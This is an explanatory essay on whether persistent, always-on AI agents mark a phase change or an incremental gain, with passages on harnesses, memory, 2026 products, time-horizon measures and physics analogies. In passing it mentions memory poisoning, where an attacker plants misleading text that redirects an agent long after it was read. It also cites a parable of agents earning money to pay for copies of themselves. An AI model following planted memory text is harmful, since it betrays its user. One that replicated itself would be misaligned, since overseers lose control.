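# Is Continuous Operation a Phase Change in AI, or an Incremental Gain?

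## What continuous operation is, and what would count as a phase change

An AI system operates continuously, or persistently, when it keeps its state and goes on acting over time, even without a new request. In the older request-response approach, the system computes only when someone asks and keeps nothing afterwards. A chatbot that translates a letter works this way. An example of continuous operation is an assistant that watches an inbox for three months, keeps a list of the senders who matter and rebooks a cancelled flight at two in the morning. Companies sell such systems as "always-on", "long-running" or "24/7" AI.

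OpenAI, Meta and Google all launched consumer products of this sort in 2026, and observers disagree about how large a step they are. Some think AI changes in kind when it runs continuously, as matter did when chemistry gave rise to biology. Others see another increment in steady progress, and still others put the threshold elsewhere, for instance at systems that learn lastingly from their own experience. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about terms, because "persistence" covers at least four properties that a system can have separately, and "phase change" can mean three different claims about progress.

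### From one model call to a persistent agent

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. In a single call, software gives the model some text, and the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a token that means "stop". A call can influence a later one only if the later call's text includes something from it. Chatbots appear to remember a conversation because the software sends the earlier turns to the model with each new message.

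If we ignore the randomness in picking tokens, we can write a call as $y = f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input text, $y$ the output text and $\theta$ the weights. Every step from a single call to a persistent agent changes $x$ and leaves $\theta$ the same.

A bare call can only produce text. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, in *From model to agent*, observe that prompting gives access only to what training has put into a model, and they describe how OpenAI gives models a computer environment so that they can run services, fetch data and produce spreadsheets. The software that connects the two is the harness. It lists the available tools in the input text: run a command, open a web page, read a file. When the model's output contains a request for one of them in an agreed format, the harness carries out the request, appends the result to the text and calls the model again:

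$$x_{n+1} = x_n \oplus y_n \oplus r_n$$

Here $r_n$ is the tool's result and $\oplus$ means joining texts end to end. The loop stops when the model returns an answer without a tool request. A language model in such a loop is an agent. Suppose a programmer asks one to fix a bug. The agent reads a file, edits a line, runs the tests, gets a failure message in its next input, and edits again. The harness has made perhaps thirty calls for that one request.

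The text $x$ grows with every pass, but it must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account in one call. In *Long-running Agents*, a survey of how engineers build these systems, Osmani (2026) points out that even a window of a million tokens fills up, and that performance degrades well before the limit, an effect known as context rot. Engineers have two remedies. The harness can replace the older part of the text with a summary, which is called compaction, or the agent can save its plan, notes and partial results as files, so that later calls can read back the parts they need. Each summary loses detail, and Osmani reports that a repeatedly summarised goal drifts away from what the user asked for. For very long jobs, Anthropic found compaction insufficient and switched to full resets, in which the harness closes the session and builds a new one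 from a structured handoff file.

The simplest version of this is a short script that practitioners call the Ralph loop. It picks the next unfinished task from a list, builds a prompt from the task and the stored notes, calls the agent, runs tests, appends what happened to a progress file, updates the list and repeats. Each pass starts with an empty context, so everything carried over from earlier passes is stored on disk. Osmani says you can build a working long-running agent this way in an evening. Commercial systems can also recover from crashes. They log every model output, tool call and result, so if the machine running the loop crashes, a new one can read the log and continue.

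A Ralph loop can run for days, but a person has to start it, and it ends when the list ends. Continuous operation also requires something to wake the agent. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) lists five parts needed around the basic loop: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. The inbox is usually a database table. Other programs write events to it (a scheduled task has come due, a background job has finished, an outside web service has sent a notice), and a worker program takes them off. If every source called the agent directly, two simultaneous events could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. Each event starts what Anthropic calls a run. The agent loop works within a session, which is the transcript of messages and tool calls, and the run then saves what the next one will need to the stored state.

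One common timer is a heartbeat, which wakes an assistant at fixed intervals to check whether anything needs attention. Bhagwat (2026), who heads a company that makes a framework for building agents, gives an example in the talk *Every Harness Will Become a Claw*. During a check, the assistant finds an apparently urgent email and, without being prompted, texts its user to ask whether it is really urgent or just spam.

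Anthropic says an always-on agent "is not actually 'always on'" and that the phrase describes the user's experience. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, the documentation for a hosting service, defines agents as "durable identities, not always-on processes", meaning that an agent exists continuously but runs only intermittently. The platform unloads an agent after about two minutes without work. Its schedule, saved checkpoints and anything it has put in its database are kept, but variables in working memory, running timers and half-finished network requests are lost. A web request, a live connection, a call from another program, an alarm or an incoming email brings the agent back with the same name and stored state.

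This design is meant to save money, because agents spend most of their time waiting, for seconds while a tool runs or for days until a human approves something. Cloudflare gives the example of 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time. Conventional hosting would need 10,000 machines that are always on, while on Cloudflare's platform only about 100 agents are active at any moment.

A persistent agent is a series of ordinary model calls joined by stored text, so at the level of individual calls its operation is not continuous. A clock or another program often sends the request that a person used to type. Anything the model computed in one run but did not save is gone by the next. Anthropic likewise notes that always-on agents use the same core loop as other agents and differ only in the architecture around it.

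This counts against the view that the model itself changes when it runs persistently, but it counts against the phase-change view in general less than it seems to. We would expect the parts to be unchanged whether or not the whole had changed in kind. A water molecule is the same in steam as in liquid water, and being a liquid or a gas is a property of very many molecules together.

### Four things that "persistence" covers

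Osmani remarks that people use "long-running" for at least three different things: reasoning over many dependent steps, a process that executes for hours or days, and an agent with an identity that outlives any one task. His division serves engineers well, but for the present dispute a slightly different one is more useful, because his "persistent agency" combines memory with constant availability and his list leaves out changes to the model itself. The four properties worth keeping apart are these:

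- a long single run, in which the agent works on one assignment for hours or days without further instructions;
- memory across sessions, in which information from one piece of work is available in a later, separate one;
- self-started action, in which the system begins work that no person has just requested;
- learning that changes the weights, so that the model itself gives different outputs for the same input text.

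Any of the first three can occur without the others. A coding agent that works through the night on a migration and retains nothing afterwards has had a long run but has no memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes ChatGPT's memory feature as a way for new conversations to start from shared context instead of from scratch, but the user still opens every conversation. A script that sends the same prompt every morning and stores nothing starts itself, but has neither memory nor a long run. Agents with long runs also came before agents with initiative. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, Isa Fulford, a member of the team behind it, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that the user initiated every task and that acting without being asked was still to come.

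Self-started action comes in degrees, and the weakest is hard to distinguish from a request made in advance. An agent told to summarise the news at eight each morning acts without a new prompt, but the user chose the task and the time. An agent that reacts to a condition ("tell me if the flight changes") has a little more latitude, because the user doesn't choose when it acts. With a heartbeat, the model's output determines whether anything happens at all. An agent that took up goals nobody had set would show a much stronger form of initiative than any of these. People who argue that initiative makes the difference need to say which degree they mean, because a simple scheduler already has the weakest.

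Everyday language is most misleading about learning. A system that stores "the user prefers aisle seats" and reads the note back next month has improved from experience in an obvious sense, but in the notation above, only $x$ has changed. Deleting the note removes the improvement, and a model too weak to use the note well gains nothing from it. Bhagwat's talk lists "continual learning" among the marks of a fully persistent agent, but uses the term to mean that the agent turns past runs into reusable instructions or modifies the code that drives it. It doesn't claim that the weights change. People who put the threshold at learning disagree with everybody else about whether learning in this looser sense is enough or a lasting change needs new weights.

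### What the persistent products of 2026 have

Google moved first, showing Gemini Spark at its developer conference in May 2026 and releasing it as a beta to American subscribers of its most expensive plan. ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini Spark* (2026) reports that Spark runs on virtual machines (simulated computers) in Google's data centres, so it keeps working when the user's phone is off. Business Standard's *Gemini Spark arrives for Google AI Ultra users* describes its three components. A task is the goal, such as planning a business trip. A schedule sets when Spark acts, either at a date and time or after an event. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for doing something in a particular way.

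Meta followed in September with Muse, an agent that runs on its own virtual machine, which also holds the user's data (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back to the user when something has changed or when it needs approval, such as before sending an email or buying something. It remembers details the user mentioned only once and makes suggestions unprompted. A separate program on the same machine, the Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet.

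OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September. Its *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents". Each has its own cloud computer and browser, and Shivam, in *Chatbots to always-on AI*, reports that a Dot keeps working on a project after the user's session ends. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that context carries over between channels, so a user can begin a project in ChatGPT and continue it in Slack. It also reports that a Dot with no assignment does what OpenAI calls proactive research in the user's connected apps. In that mode it can only read, so it cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser.

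| | Long single run | Memory across sessions | Self-started action | Learning that changes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots (OpenAI) | Yes, after the session ends | Yes, across ChatGPT and Slack | Yes, but read-only when it has no assignment | OpenAI claims learning from feedback; The Indian Express gives no mechanism |
| Muse (Meta) | Yes, after the app closes | Yes, until the user tells it to forget | Yes, as unprompted suggestions | Meta describes none while the agent runs |
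| Gemini Spark (Google) | Yes, with the device off | Yes, at least as stored skills | Yes, on a schedule or after an event | Google claims improvement with use; skills are stored instructions |

All three products therefore have the first three properties in some form. On the last column, Android Authority's *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you* reports Google's statement that Spark gets better at learning a user's preferences the more one uses it, and OpenAI says something similar of Dots. Stored notes and instructions would be enough to produce that effect, so neither statement is evidence of more. Meta lets people opt out of having their interactions used to train its models, which implies that some interactions eventually affect the weights. But that happens when Meta next trains a model for everybody, and the individual agent does not change its own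 weights as it works.

Anthropic also explains why these products arrived together. It attributes the "resurgence" of always-on agents largely to better models, which are more reliable at inferring what a user wants and knowing when to check in, and which cost less to run, especially on long jobs. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, its Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5, compared with a 40% saving on typical workloads. Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in crediting them. If its explanation is right, though, ordinary improvement made persistence practical. That doesn't rule out something new happening once persistence became practical.

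### What physicists mean by a phase transition

When water is heated at normal atmospheric pressure, its density falls by only about 4% between 20 °C and just under 100 °C. At 100 °C the temperature stops rising although heat continues to flow in, and the liquid turns into steam that takes up about 1,600 times the volume. Nobody would expect this from the small changes up to 99 °C. A phase transition is an abrupt change of this sort in a system's large-scale behaviour as some condition, called the control parameter, passes a critical value. Here the control parameter is temperature. The order parameter is the quantity whose change marks the transition. For boiling, physicists use the difference in density between the liquid and the vapour.

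That difference depends on the pressure. At about 163 atmospheres, water boils at 350 °C, and the liquid is only five times as dense as the steam. At the critical point, 374 °C and 218 atmospheres, the difference reaches zero, and beyond it there is no boiling and no boundary between liquid and gas. Water can therefore become steam without any jump in density. If cold water is compressed to 250 atmospheres, heated to 400 °C and then decompressed, it becomes the same steam that boiling and further heating would have produced.

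The last few pages described how to build a persistent agent from a single model call in small, unremarkable steps. That doesn't rule out a phase change, because a smooth route between two states doesn't show that the states are alike or that every other route between them is smooth. Pointing out how different a chatbot is from an always-on agent doesn't establish a phase change either, because a difference between endpoints doesn't show whether there was a jump on the way.

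Some transitions have no jump even at the critical value. Iron begins to magnetise spontaneously when it cools through 770 °C. Its magnetisation, the order parameter in this case, is zero above that temperature and grows from zero below it, so its curve against temperature has a sharp corner but no gap.

Anyone who claims that AI undergoes a phase change should name both parameters. Osmani comes fairly close. He sees "a phase change in what's economically feasible to delegate". His reason is that an agent that runs for ten minutes can fix a small bug, while one that runs for ten hours can handle an entire feature. The control parameter is then the length of the run, and the order parameter is the amount of work worth delegating. This claim is usable, but his examples are again endpoints. We would have to look at agents that run for one, two and five hours to find out whether the amount of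 delegable work jumps somewhere between ten minutes and ten hours or rises gradually.

### Three claims that "phase change" can make about AI

Two of the claims are about the path of some measure over time, so they need a measure. The one that comes up most often is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR records how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. One way to write the curve is

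$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $k$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since $p(h) = 1/2$. A stricter success rate gives a shorter horizon. With $k = 1$, for instance, the 80% horizon is a quarter of $h$.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a person, not by how long the system runs. A task that takes a person eight hours counts as eight hours even if a model finishes it in ten minutes. An agent that has watched an inbox for three months may never have done anything that would take a person more than five minutes. Reports that an agent "worked for thirty hours" give elapsed time, and nobody can convert that into a time horizon without knowing how long the same work would take a person.

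A discontinuity is a jump in a measure far above what its past trend predicted, sized in years of progress at the old rate. For a quantity that has been doubling every $d$ months, the size of the jump in months is

$$s = d \, \log_2 \frac{\text{observed value}}{\text{predicted value}}$$

Suppose time horizons have been doubling every four months and the trend predicts eight hours for the next system. If the system reaches 128 hours, it is four doublings, or sixteen months, ahead of the trend. If it reaches ten hours, it is about five weeks ahead, which would be lost in the normal scatter of the data. The claim that progress will jump above the trend is the one most like boiling, and also the easiest to refute, provided that people can agree on the measure and the trend beforehand.

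A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress without a jump in the level, like the corner in the curve for iron. It attracts less attention than a jump at first but can matter more later. If the doubling time falls from eight months to four, then after sixteen months the measure is as far ahead of its old trend as if it had suddenly jumped by sixteen months of progress, and its lead keeps growing. Osmani cites METR's figure of a doubling about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which on its face is a trend break. The consumer products described above cannot have caused it, because they arrived two years after it began, but the spread of simpler agent loops might have contributed.

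The remaining claim is that persistent systems show a new kind of behaviour that no existing measure records. Osmani makes this claim in passing when he writes that persistence "changes what the agent is". One of his examples is memory drift, in which an agent picks up a shortcut from a few untypical cases, stores it, and weeks later applies it everywhere. A system that forgets after every conversation cannot be scored on memory drift, just as a single molecule has no boiling point.

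The claim of a phase change is too easy to satisfy if any new behaviour counts. Almost any new product does something that its predecessors did not, and an unprompted calendar reminder would be new without being a phase change. To be worth arguing over, the claim has to specify the behaviour in advance and give some reason to think that many short, separate runs could not add up to it. A smooth trend in METR's time horizons does not refute the claim, because each task in METR's set is self-contained, with a defined start and finish, and the model begins it without any history of earlier ones. The test can measure how long a job an agent is able to complete, but memory from last month or a decision to start work unasked could not affect the score.

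## The view that continuous operation is a phase change

People who see continuous operation as a phase change think METR's tests can't measure the most important differences. UN University Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes the arrival of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs in the background on a user's own computer, as "a rupture" comparable to Linux or the iPhone. It argues that the current wave of AI is defined by the fact that it "runs without being summoned", not by smarter models. In *From agents to the Chorus*, von Csefalvay (2025) calls even the most sophisticated agents "fundamentally episodic" because they wake up, finish a task and go dormant. He expects systems that are always present to change AI's "very character".

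His standard is stricter than it sounds. He thinks that adding an external memory store to a language model only imitates persistence convincingly, so the consumer products of 2026 would fail his test. He also expects no sharp line between today's agents and the systems he has in mind, which is surprising because he believes continuous operation is a change of kind.

### What people mean by the comparison with life

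On this view, once software organises model calls into a system that keeps going, we need new concepts to describe the whole, although each call works exactly as before. The analogy is with living cells. A sugar molecule obeys the same laws inside a bacterium as in a jar, but the bacterium uses the sugar's energy to rebuild its own parts, and so stays able to take in more sugar. Biologists describe this with concepts such as metabolism, injury and death, which don't apply to a single molecule. In a slide about the single-celled organism Tetrahymena, Ikegami (2026), who works on artificial life, writes that the cell "isn't just chemistry happening" but an agent that keeps itself going.

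It is unclear who first made this comparison for AI agents. The essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* makes a similar one, listing the origin of life, language and markets as earlier thresholds of the same sort, but its threshold is financial. An imaginary agent earns $40 for building a web page, spends $30 on model calls, and eventually has enough money to pay for a copy of itself. The essay calls its scenarios parables and says that agents couldn't yet survive this way. Dots and Muse run continuously but are far from meeting this condition, since they stop when somebody stops paying for them. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) likens simple prompt-response systems to anaerobic bacteria and agents to organisms with a faster metabolism, but offers this only as a "conceptual lens".

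Whether new concepts are necessary is a question about software as well as biology, and Foster (2026) gives the most developed answer for software in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. Operating systems manage processes, which are running programs. Foster writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An operating system can cap a process's memory and kill it for exceeding the cap, but it has no way to represent what the process is for, or whether stopping it would waste three weeks of accumulated knowledge. For agents, Foster wants budgets tied to the value of a goal, and permissions that an agent can partly delegate and later revoke.

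Continuous operation also raises the question of whether an assistant has moved or died when a company replaces the model behind it. This question doesn't arise for a system that keeps nothing after a request. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) says that the assistant has moved, provided that its identity, memory and code continue, and treats the model, the harness and the server as replaceable.

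This is decent evidence that persistence creates new engineering problems, but weaker evidence of a phase change. Foster himself points out that long-running services already persist and that background programs already act unprompted, and he calls each change he proposes an extension of existing work. He thinks modern agents are different because they devise their course of action while running, and he places that ability on a continuum. The ability doesn't depend on continuous operation, since an agent that fixes one bug and then forgets everything also has it.

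### One contract and a year of contracts

Suppose a company asks a model to review a supplier's contract. The model flags a clause that renews the contract automatically on 31 December unless the company gives 90 days' notice, and the job is over. Now suppose the company puts the same model in charge of all its contracts for a year, as a persistent agent with its own files and memory. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes this kind of agent.

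| What differs over the year | Does it come from persistence alone? |
|---|---|
| The agent reads 200 contracts | No. 200 separate requests would cover them |
| It searches the company's files and writes to suppliers | No. An agent with a single assignment can have the same tools and permissions |
| In October it asks a supplier for a concession that the supplier made in March | Yes, though a person could paste the March emails into a new request |
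| In September it cancels a contract that is about to renew | Yes, though a calendar reminder and a request would do |
| It notes that a supplier is difficult, writes stiffer letters, gets stiffer replies and strengthens the note | Partly. It needs memory and also permission to send letters |
| In July the company replaces the model and must decide which of the agent's notes and commitments still hold | Partly. The notes come from persistence, the commitments from authority to make them |

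Since the weights stay the same all year, persistence doesn't change how the model responds to a given text. It affects which texts exist, when calls happen and what the agent's earlier actions have done to the world.

An attentive employee with a chatbot could match the remembered concession and the timely cancellation. The employee could even reproduce the souring correspondence, but only by providing the persistence manually, keeping notes and pasting them into each request. The case for a phase change therefore has to rest on what happens over many calls rather than on what one call produces. Four main arguments take this form.

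### Accumulation

1. A persistent agent can keep the results of its work.
2. Some of those results make its later work better or cheaper.
3. A request-response system starts every request from the same point.
4. Therefore a persistent agent improves the longer it runs, and a request-response system does not.

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a small demonstration in 2026 when he let an agent adjust the training of a small language model. In about two days, freeCodeCamp reports, the agent ran roughly 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that helped. The changes also worked in combination, so if each had improved the model by 1% (an invented figure), together they would have improved it by $1.01^{20} - 1$, or 22%. An agent that restarted from the original version each time would have ended with 1%.

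The setting was favourable, because the agent could measure every result and the program was only 630 lines long (Fortune, 2026). The consultancy Bain expects long-running agents to build up knowledge of a company's business in a similar way, but adds that many of their capabilities "remain unproven at scale".

If the argument is sound, it establishes a trend break for the individual agent, whose performance starts to rise with time in use, but it doesn't show that AI as a whole progresses faster. People already save what they learn from chatbots and build on it, so that kind of accumulation is part of the existing trend. Agents would speed up overall progress only if they accumulated useful results faster than people with chatbots do, and if those results kept making further ones easier to find.

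### Closed feedback

1. A persistent agent's actions change the world.
2. The agent later reads the changed world and acts on it.
3. Over many rounds, such a loop can amplify small differences that one round would hardly show.
4. Therefore a persistent agent can behave in ways that tests of short runs don't reveal.

Willison (2025) records a definition by the engineer Solomon Hykes that captures the first two premises: "An AI agent is an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop." (An LLM is a large language model.) The quarrel with the supplier shows the third. Let $e_n$ be the agent's excess hostility in round $n$, and suppose that each round multiplies it by a constant:

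$$e_{n+1} = g\,e_n$$

The quarrel dies down when $g = 0.95$ and escalates when $g = 1.05$. After five rounds, the hostility is at 77% of its starting value in the first case and 128% in the second, a difference an observer could easily mistake for noise. After fifty rounds, it is at 8% and more than 1,100%. A small change in $g$ around 1 therefore makes a large difference only over many rounds.

This argument supports the claim of a new kind of behaviour and gives a reason why separate short runs wouldn't show it. It could also support the claim of a discontinuity, since a small change to a model might push $g$ past 1. Proponents would have to measure $g$ for real agents to show that this happens.

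Some feedback occurs without persistence. A coding agent that reads its own test results is already in a closed loop, as is a thermostat. Persistence adds time for slow effects to come back to the agent. Foster gives the example of an attacker who gets a misleading text into an agent's memory, where it can redirect the agent long after the agent first read it.

### Initiative, and what is worth delegating

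1. A request-response system does no more work than people request.
2. People have limited attention for making requests.
3. An agent that starts its own work doesn't need the requests.
4. Therefore human attention no longer limits how much work AI does.

Karpathy concluded from his experiment that "you can't be there to prompt the next thing," according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. He limits the advice to areas with objective measures of success.

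That limit matters because checking AI's work takes attention too. Suppose a manager has an hour a day for AI, and each task takes her one minute to request and four to check. She gets through 12 tasks. If the agent starts its own work but she still checks all of it, she gets through 15. If it starts its own work and she checks only one task in ten, she gets through 150. If her output had been doubling every year, the jump from 12 to 150 would put it more than three and a half years ahead of the trend. The argument could therefore establish a discontinuity in the amount of work done, but not in what AI can do. It also depends on people being able to safely stop checking most of the work, which is plausible where a program can score every result, as in Karpathy's experiment, but much less so for contracts.

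Work that an AI starts on its own can even take up its user's attention. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, uses the term "activation problem" for the decision whether to act at all. His example is an assistant that receives a critical warning from work, a burst of messages about a school event and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. If it interrupts the user for each one, it has noticed everything but failed to judge what matters. Ferreira thinks most current systems don't yet make that judgement and instead wait for a request, a schedule or some other outside trigger.

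Osmani makes a narrower claim, that the phase change is in what is worth delegating, and this doesn't depend on initiative. In a hypothetical case, delegating a ten-minute bug fix wastes time if it takes fifteen minutes to describe and check, but delegating a ten-hour feature that takes one hour to specify and two to review saves seven hours. He cites an Anthropic report of more than 30 hours of autonomous coding, including a run that produced an 11,000-line chat application. He also describes an agent that spent a few days building a program for cosmology calculations, whose results agreed with those of the standard program to within 1%.

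On this reasoning, each job has its own break-even point, so the total amount delegated jumps only if many jobs reach that point at about the same time. Otherwise it rises gradually as runs get longer. Osmani also says that defining a day's work clearly enough for an agent is harder than doing the work oneself, and where that is true, delegation isn't worthwhile. If Osmani's main claim holds, it establishes a discontinuity in delegation. That discontinuity would require only long single runs, even if the agent kept no memory from one day to the next.

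### Interaction

1. Agents that last can meet repeatedly and leave information for one another.
2. Large populations of interacting units often behave in ways that no single unit does.
3. Therefore populations of persistent agents can show behaviour that is absent from any agent on its own.

In February 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Into the mist* about Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and reply to one another. He called it the first "agent ecology" to combine scale with the messiness of the real world. Earlier demonstrations had involved tens or perhaps hundreds of agents, while Moltbook had tens of thousands. He compared it to a Wright brothers demonstration and mostly asked what would follow, such as what happens when the agents have a currency to trade with, when they offer people money to do tasks for them, or when a developer uses the site to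 train the next models. He wrote that "Quantity has a quality all its own" and expected all of this to happen unusually fast and at an unusual scale.

Clark doesn't call this a phase change, but his remark about quantity would also describe one, such as water boiling. If sound, the argument would establish a new kind of behaviour. Its second premise has good support. Foster cites the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and amplified a collapse in the stock market. Those programs were much simpler than language models, so the effect doesn't depend on intelligent agents.

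The argument may not depend on persistent agents either. A lasting shared record and a steady supply of short-lived agents could be enough. Clark describes Moltbook as a giant shared scratchpad and asks how agents might use it to influence "blank slate" agents that arrive for the first time. These newcomers have no memories of their own, but they can read what others posted on the site last week and add posts for others to find. Clark's comparison also jumps from hundreds of agents to tens of thousands, so it can't show whether collective behaviour sets in at a particular number or grows steadily with the population.

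## The view that continuous operation is an incremental gain

People who see continuous operation as an incremental gain can accept that persistent agents accumulate notes, start their own work and influence one another, but they don't think these effects add up to a change in kind. Karpathy came close to this view in a February 2026 post, which Willison quotes, about OpenClaw and similar programs that people were by then calling "claws". He wrote that "Claws are now a new layer on top of LLM agents", as agents had been a new layer on top of language models. He said the new layer improves orchestration, scheduling, context, tool calls and "a kind of persistence". Ordinary agents already had several of these.

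Karpathy's description of a new layer fits the incremental view, because a new layer leaves what is beneath it unchanged. But agents were also a layer, and they turned a program that could only write text into one that could run commands, so his description doesn't settle whether continuous operation is an incremental gain.

*AGI is not a milestone*, from AI as Normal Technology, goes further and argues that no clear capability threshold has particular significance. This claim is about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), so a similar claim about persistence needs separate arguments.

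### One model, many calls

Every decision a persistent agent makes is the output of an ordinary model call. Someone could paste the text the harness assembled for that call into a single request and, randomness aside, get the same answer. The agent therefore can't make a decision that the model couldn't have made on request. If the model doesn't recognise that a contract clause is legally void, the agent will still miss the problem after running for months.

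This limits each decision, but not what many decisions can achieve together. Someone who knows only the times table up to nine can multiply two twenty-digit numbers with pencil and paper, though not in one step. Computer science has an exact version of this. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can't check whether brackets match in formulas of unlimited length, because it must track how many are open, and that number can exceed the number of states. If the machine can also use an unlimited notepad, it needs only a few states.

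A loop can also turn an occasional success into a dependable one. Suppose a model writes a working program in 20% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and the harness can test each one. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - 0.8^n$$

which is 89% for ten attempts. If the model never succeeds, more attempts don't help, and if nothing can tell a good attempt from a bad one, ten are no better than one. A persistent agent therefore depends on what its model can do at least occasionally, but it can far exceed what the model does reliably.

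So the claim that an agent can't do more than its model is wrong about whole jobs. But this gives only limited support to the phase-change view, because the notepad and the repeated attempts require a loop and some storage, which a coding agent on a ten-minute task already has. Neither requires the agent to run for months or to start work unasked.

Those who see a phase change can reply that organisms also consist entirely of chemistry. The fact that the parts are unchanged is therefore not enough to show that the gain is incremental.

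However, the reply provides no evidence that a change in kind has happened. A puddle also consists entirely of chemistry. A bacterium is different because its reactions are arranged so that their products maintain the arrangement, and a defender of the phase change would have to identify an arrangement that plays a similar role in an agent. Many model calls and a lot of stored text aren't enough, since an archive of ten thousand machine-translated letters has both. The reply also leaves the limit on single decisions in place, so an agent that overlooks the void clause will keep overlooking it until it receives new information from outside.

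### The loop came before the usefulness

Within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, two people independently published programs that ran it in an open-ended loop with memory. If such a loop were enough to cause a phase change in AI, the change should have happened that spring.

Yohei Nakajima, who according to Fortune (2023) is mainly an investor, had set out to build an autonomous startup founder. His program, BabyAGI, takes an objective and a first task from the user. It calls a language model to do the task and stores the result in a database. It then calls the model again to propose further tasks based on the result, and a third time to put the task list in order. Then it takes the top task and repeats the process. The documentation of *BabyAGI* says the program is 105 lines of code and warns that running it continuously, as Nakajima intended, could be expensive. The original version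 could write about a task such as booking a flight but couldn't carry it out. Other developers soon made versions that could act.

The other program, Toran Bruce Richards' AutoGPT, could search the web, write files and run code. People credited it with some impressive feats. New Atlas' *The insane promise* reports that Joshua Browder gave AutoGPT access to his bank account and email, and that it then apparently negotiated a $100 credit and 20% off from the cable company Comcast. Browder heads DoNotPay, which makes a consumer-rights app, and the reporter suspected that the app had done most of the work.

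Researchers had mixed results with AutoGPT. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) found that an AutoGPT-style agent beat models trained by imitation for the same decision tasks, and that it did best with GPT-4. *AutoGen* (2023), written by the developers of a rival framework, reported that AutoGPT struggled with complex rules and was hard to get to follow the instructions for a set of browser tasks. Developers who tried it for real work reported worse results. According to Chatterjee, in *You Shouldn’t Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, it often got stuck in loops and produced nothing over long periods. A common explanation was that AutoGPT lost track of what it had already done and so attempted the same subtask again. The *Auto-GPT* documentation warned that it might not do well in complex business settings, and asked users to share their results if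 it did.

*GAIA* (Mialon et al., 2023) provides the most useful numbers because it tested the same model with and without the loop. The benchmark has 466 questions. Each has a single short answer, such as a clinical trial's enrolment listed on a government website, and finding it usually takes several steps. The last column below combines the three difficulty levels, weighted by the number of questions.

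| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 4.2% |
| AutoGPT running GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4 with tools that a person chose for each question | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 92% |

Overall, adding the loop led to about two more correct answers out of 466 questions. The loop took 7.6 minutes on average for a Level 1 question, compared with 11 seconds for GPT-4 alone and 6.8 minutes for a person. GPT-4 did three times as well when a person picked its tools, so it could make some use of tools but was bad at managing the process on its own.

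By 2026, several agents had risen to about 92% on GAIA, level with people, according to Steel.dev, a vendor's tracker of agent scores. Some of the gain may come from answers leaking into training data, which Mialon and colleagues had expected to happen over time. Willison quotes Karpathy as saying in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Karpathy credits the models' much higher quality, greater long-term coherence and greater tenacity. This is one expert's impression of coding agents, and he says it comes with caveats.

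Harnesses, the programs that run models as agents, matter a great deal too, which makes the incremental view harder to defend than if only the models had improved. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) shows the effect of changing the model by running different models in the same harnesses on GAIA's 165 public questions. With one harness, HAL Generalist Agent, DeepSeek V3 scored 36% and Claude Opus 4 scored 65%, according to *GAIA Benchmark*.

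Changing the program can make an even bigger difference, or none. GPT-4.1 scored 50% in both programs the project used. Claude Opus 4.1, however, scored 68% with HAL Generalist Agent, according to the project's page *Claude Opus 4.1 High (August 2025)*. Another entry for the same model scored 25% and cost more than twice as much, presumably because it used the other program. These are single runs, so the exact gaps aren't reliable. Still, Mialon and colleagues may well have been right to suspect that part of AutoGPT's failure came from how it used GPT-4 rather than from GPT-4 itself.

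AutoGPT's failure shows that a loop with memory isn't sufficient to cross the threshold, but it doesn't show that the loop is unnecessary. To show that, someone would need a modern model that does the same work without a loop. No model can do this for a job like booking a flight, because a bare model call only produces text. This leaves open whether anything changes when an agent that already has a loop also runs continuously.

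The history of AutoGPT refutes the claim that this architecture changes AI in kind regardless of the model. Defenders of the phase change can still coherently claim that persistence makes the difference once the model is good enough. But the quantity that reaches a critical value is then the model's quality, which improved through ordinary training. Persistence would play the role that pressure plays for water, determining whether heating makes the volume jump suddenly or change smoothly. Defenders would then have to give up the idea that switching on continuous operation is itself the phase change.

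### Why a slightly worse version usually comes first

The third argument for the incremental view is more general and predates persistent agents. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, argues that when many people are trying to build something valuable, somebody usually builds a slightly worse version first.

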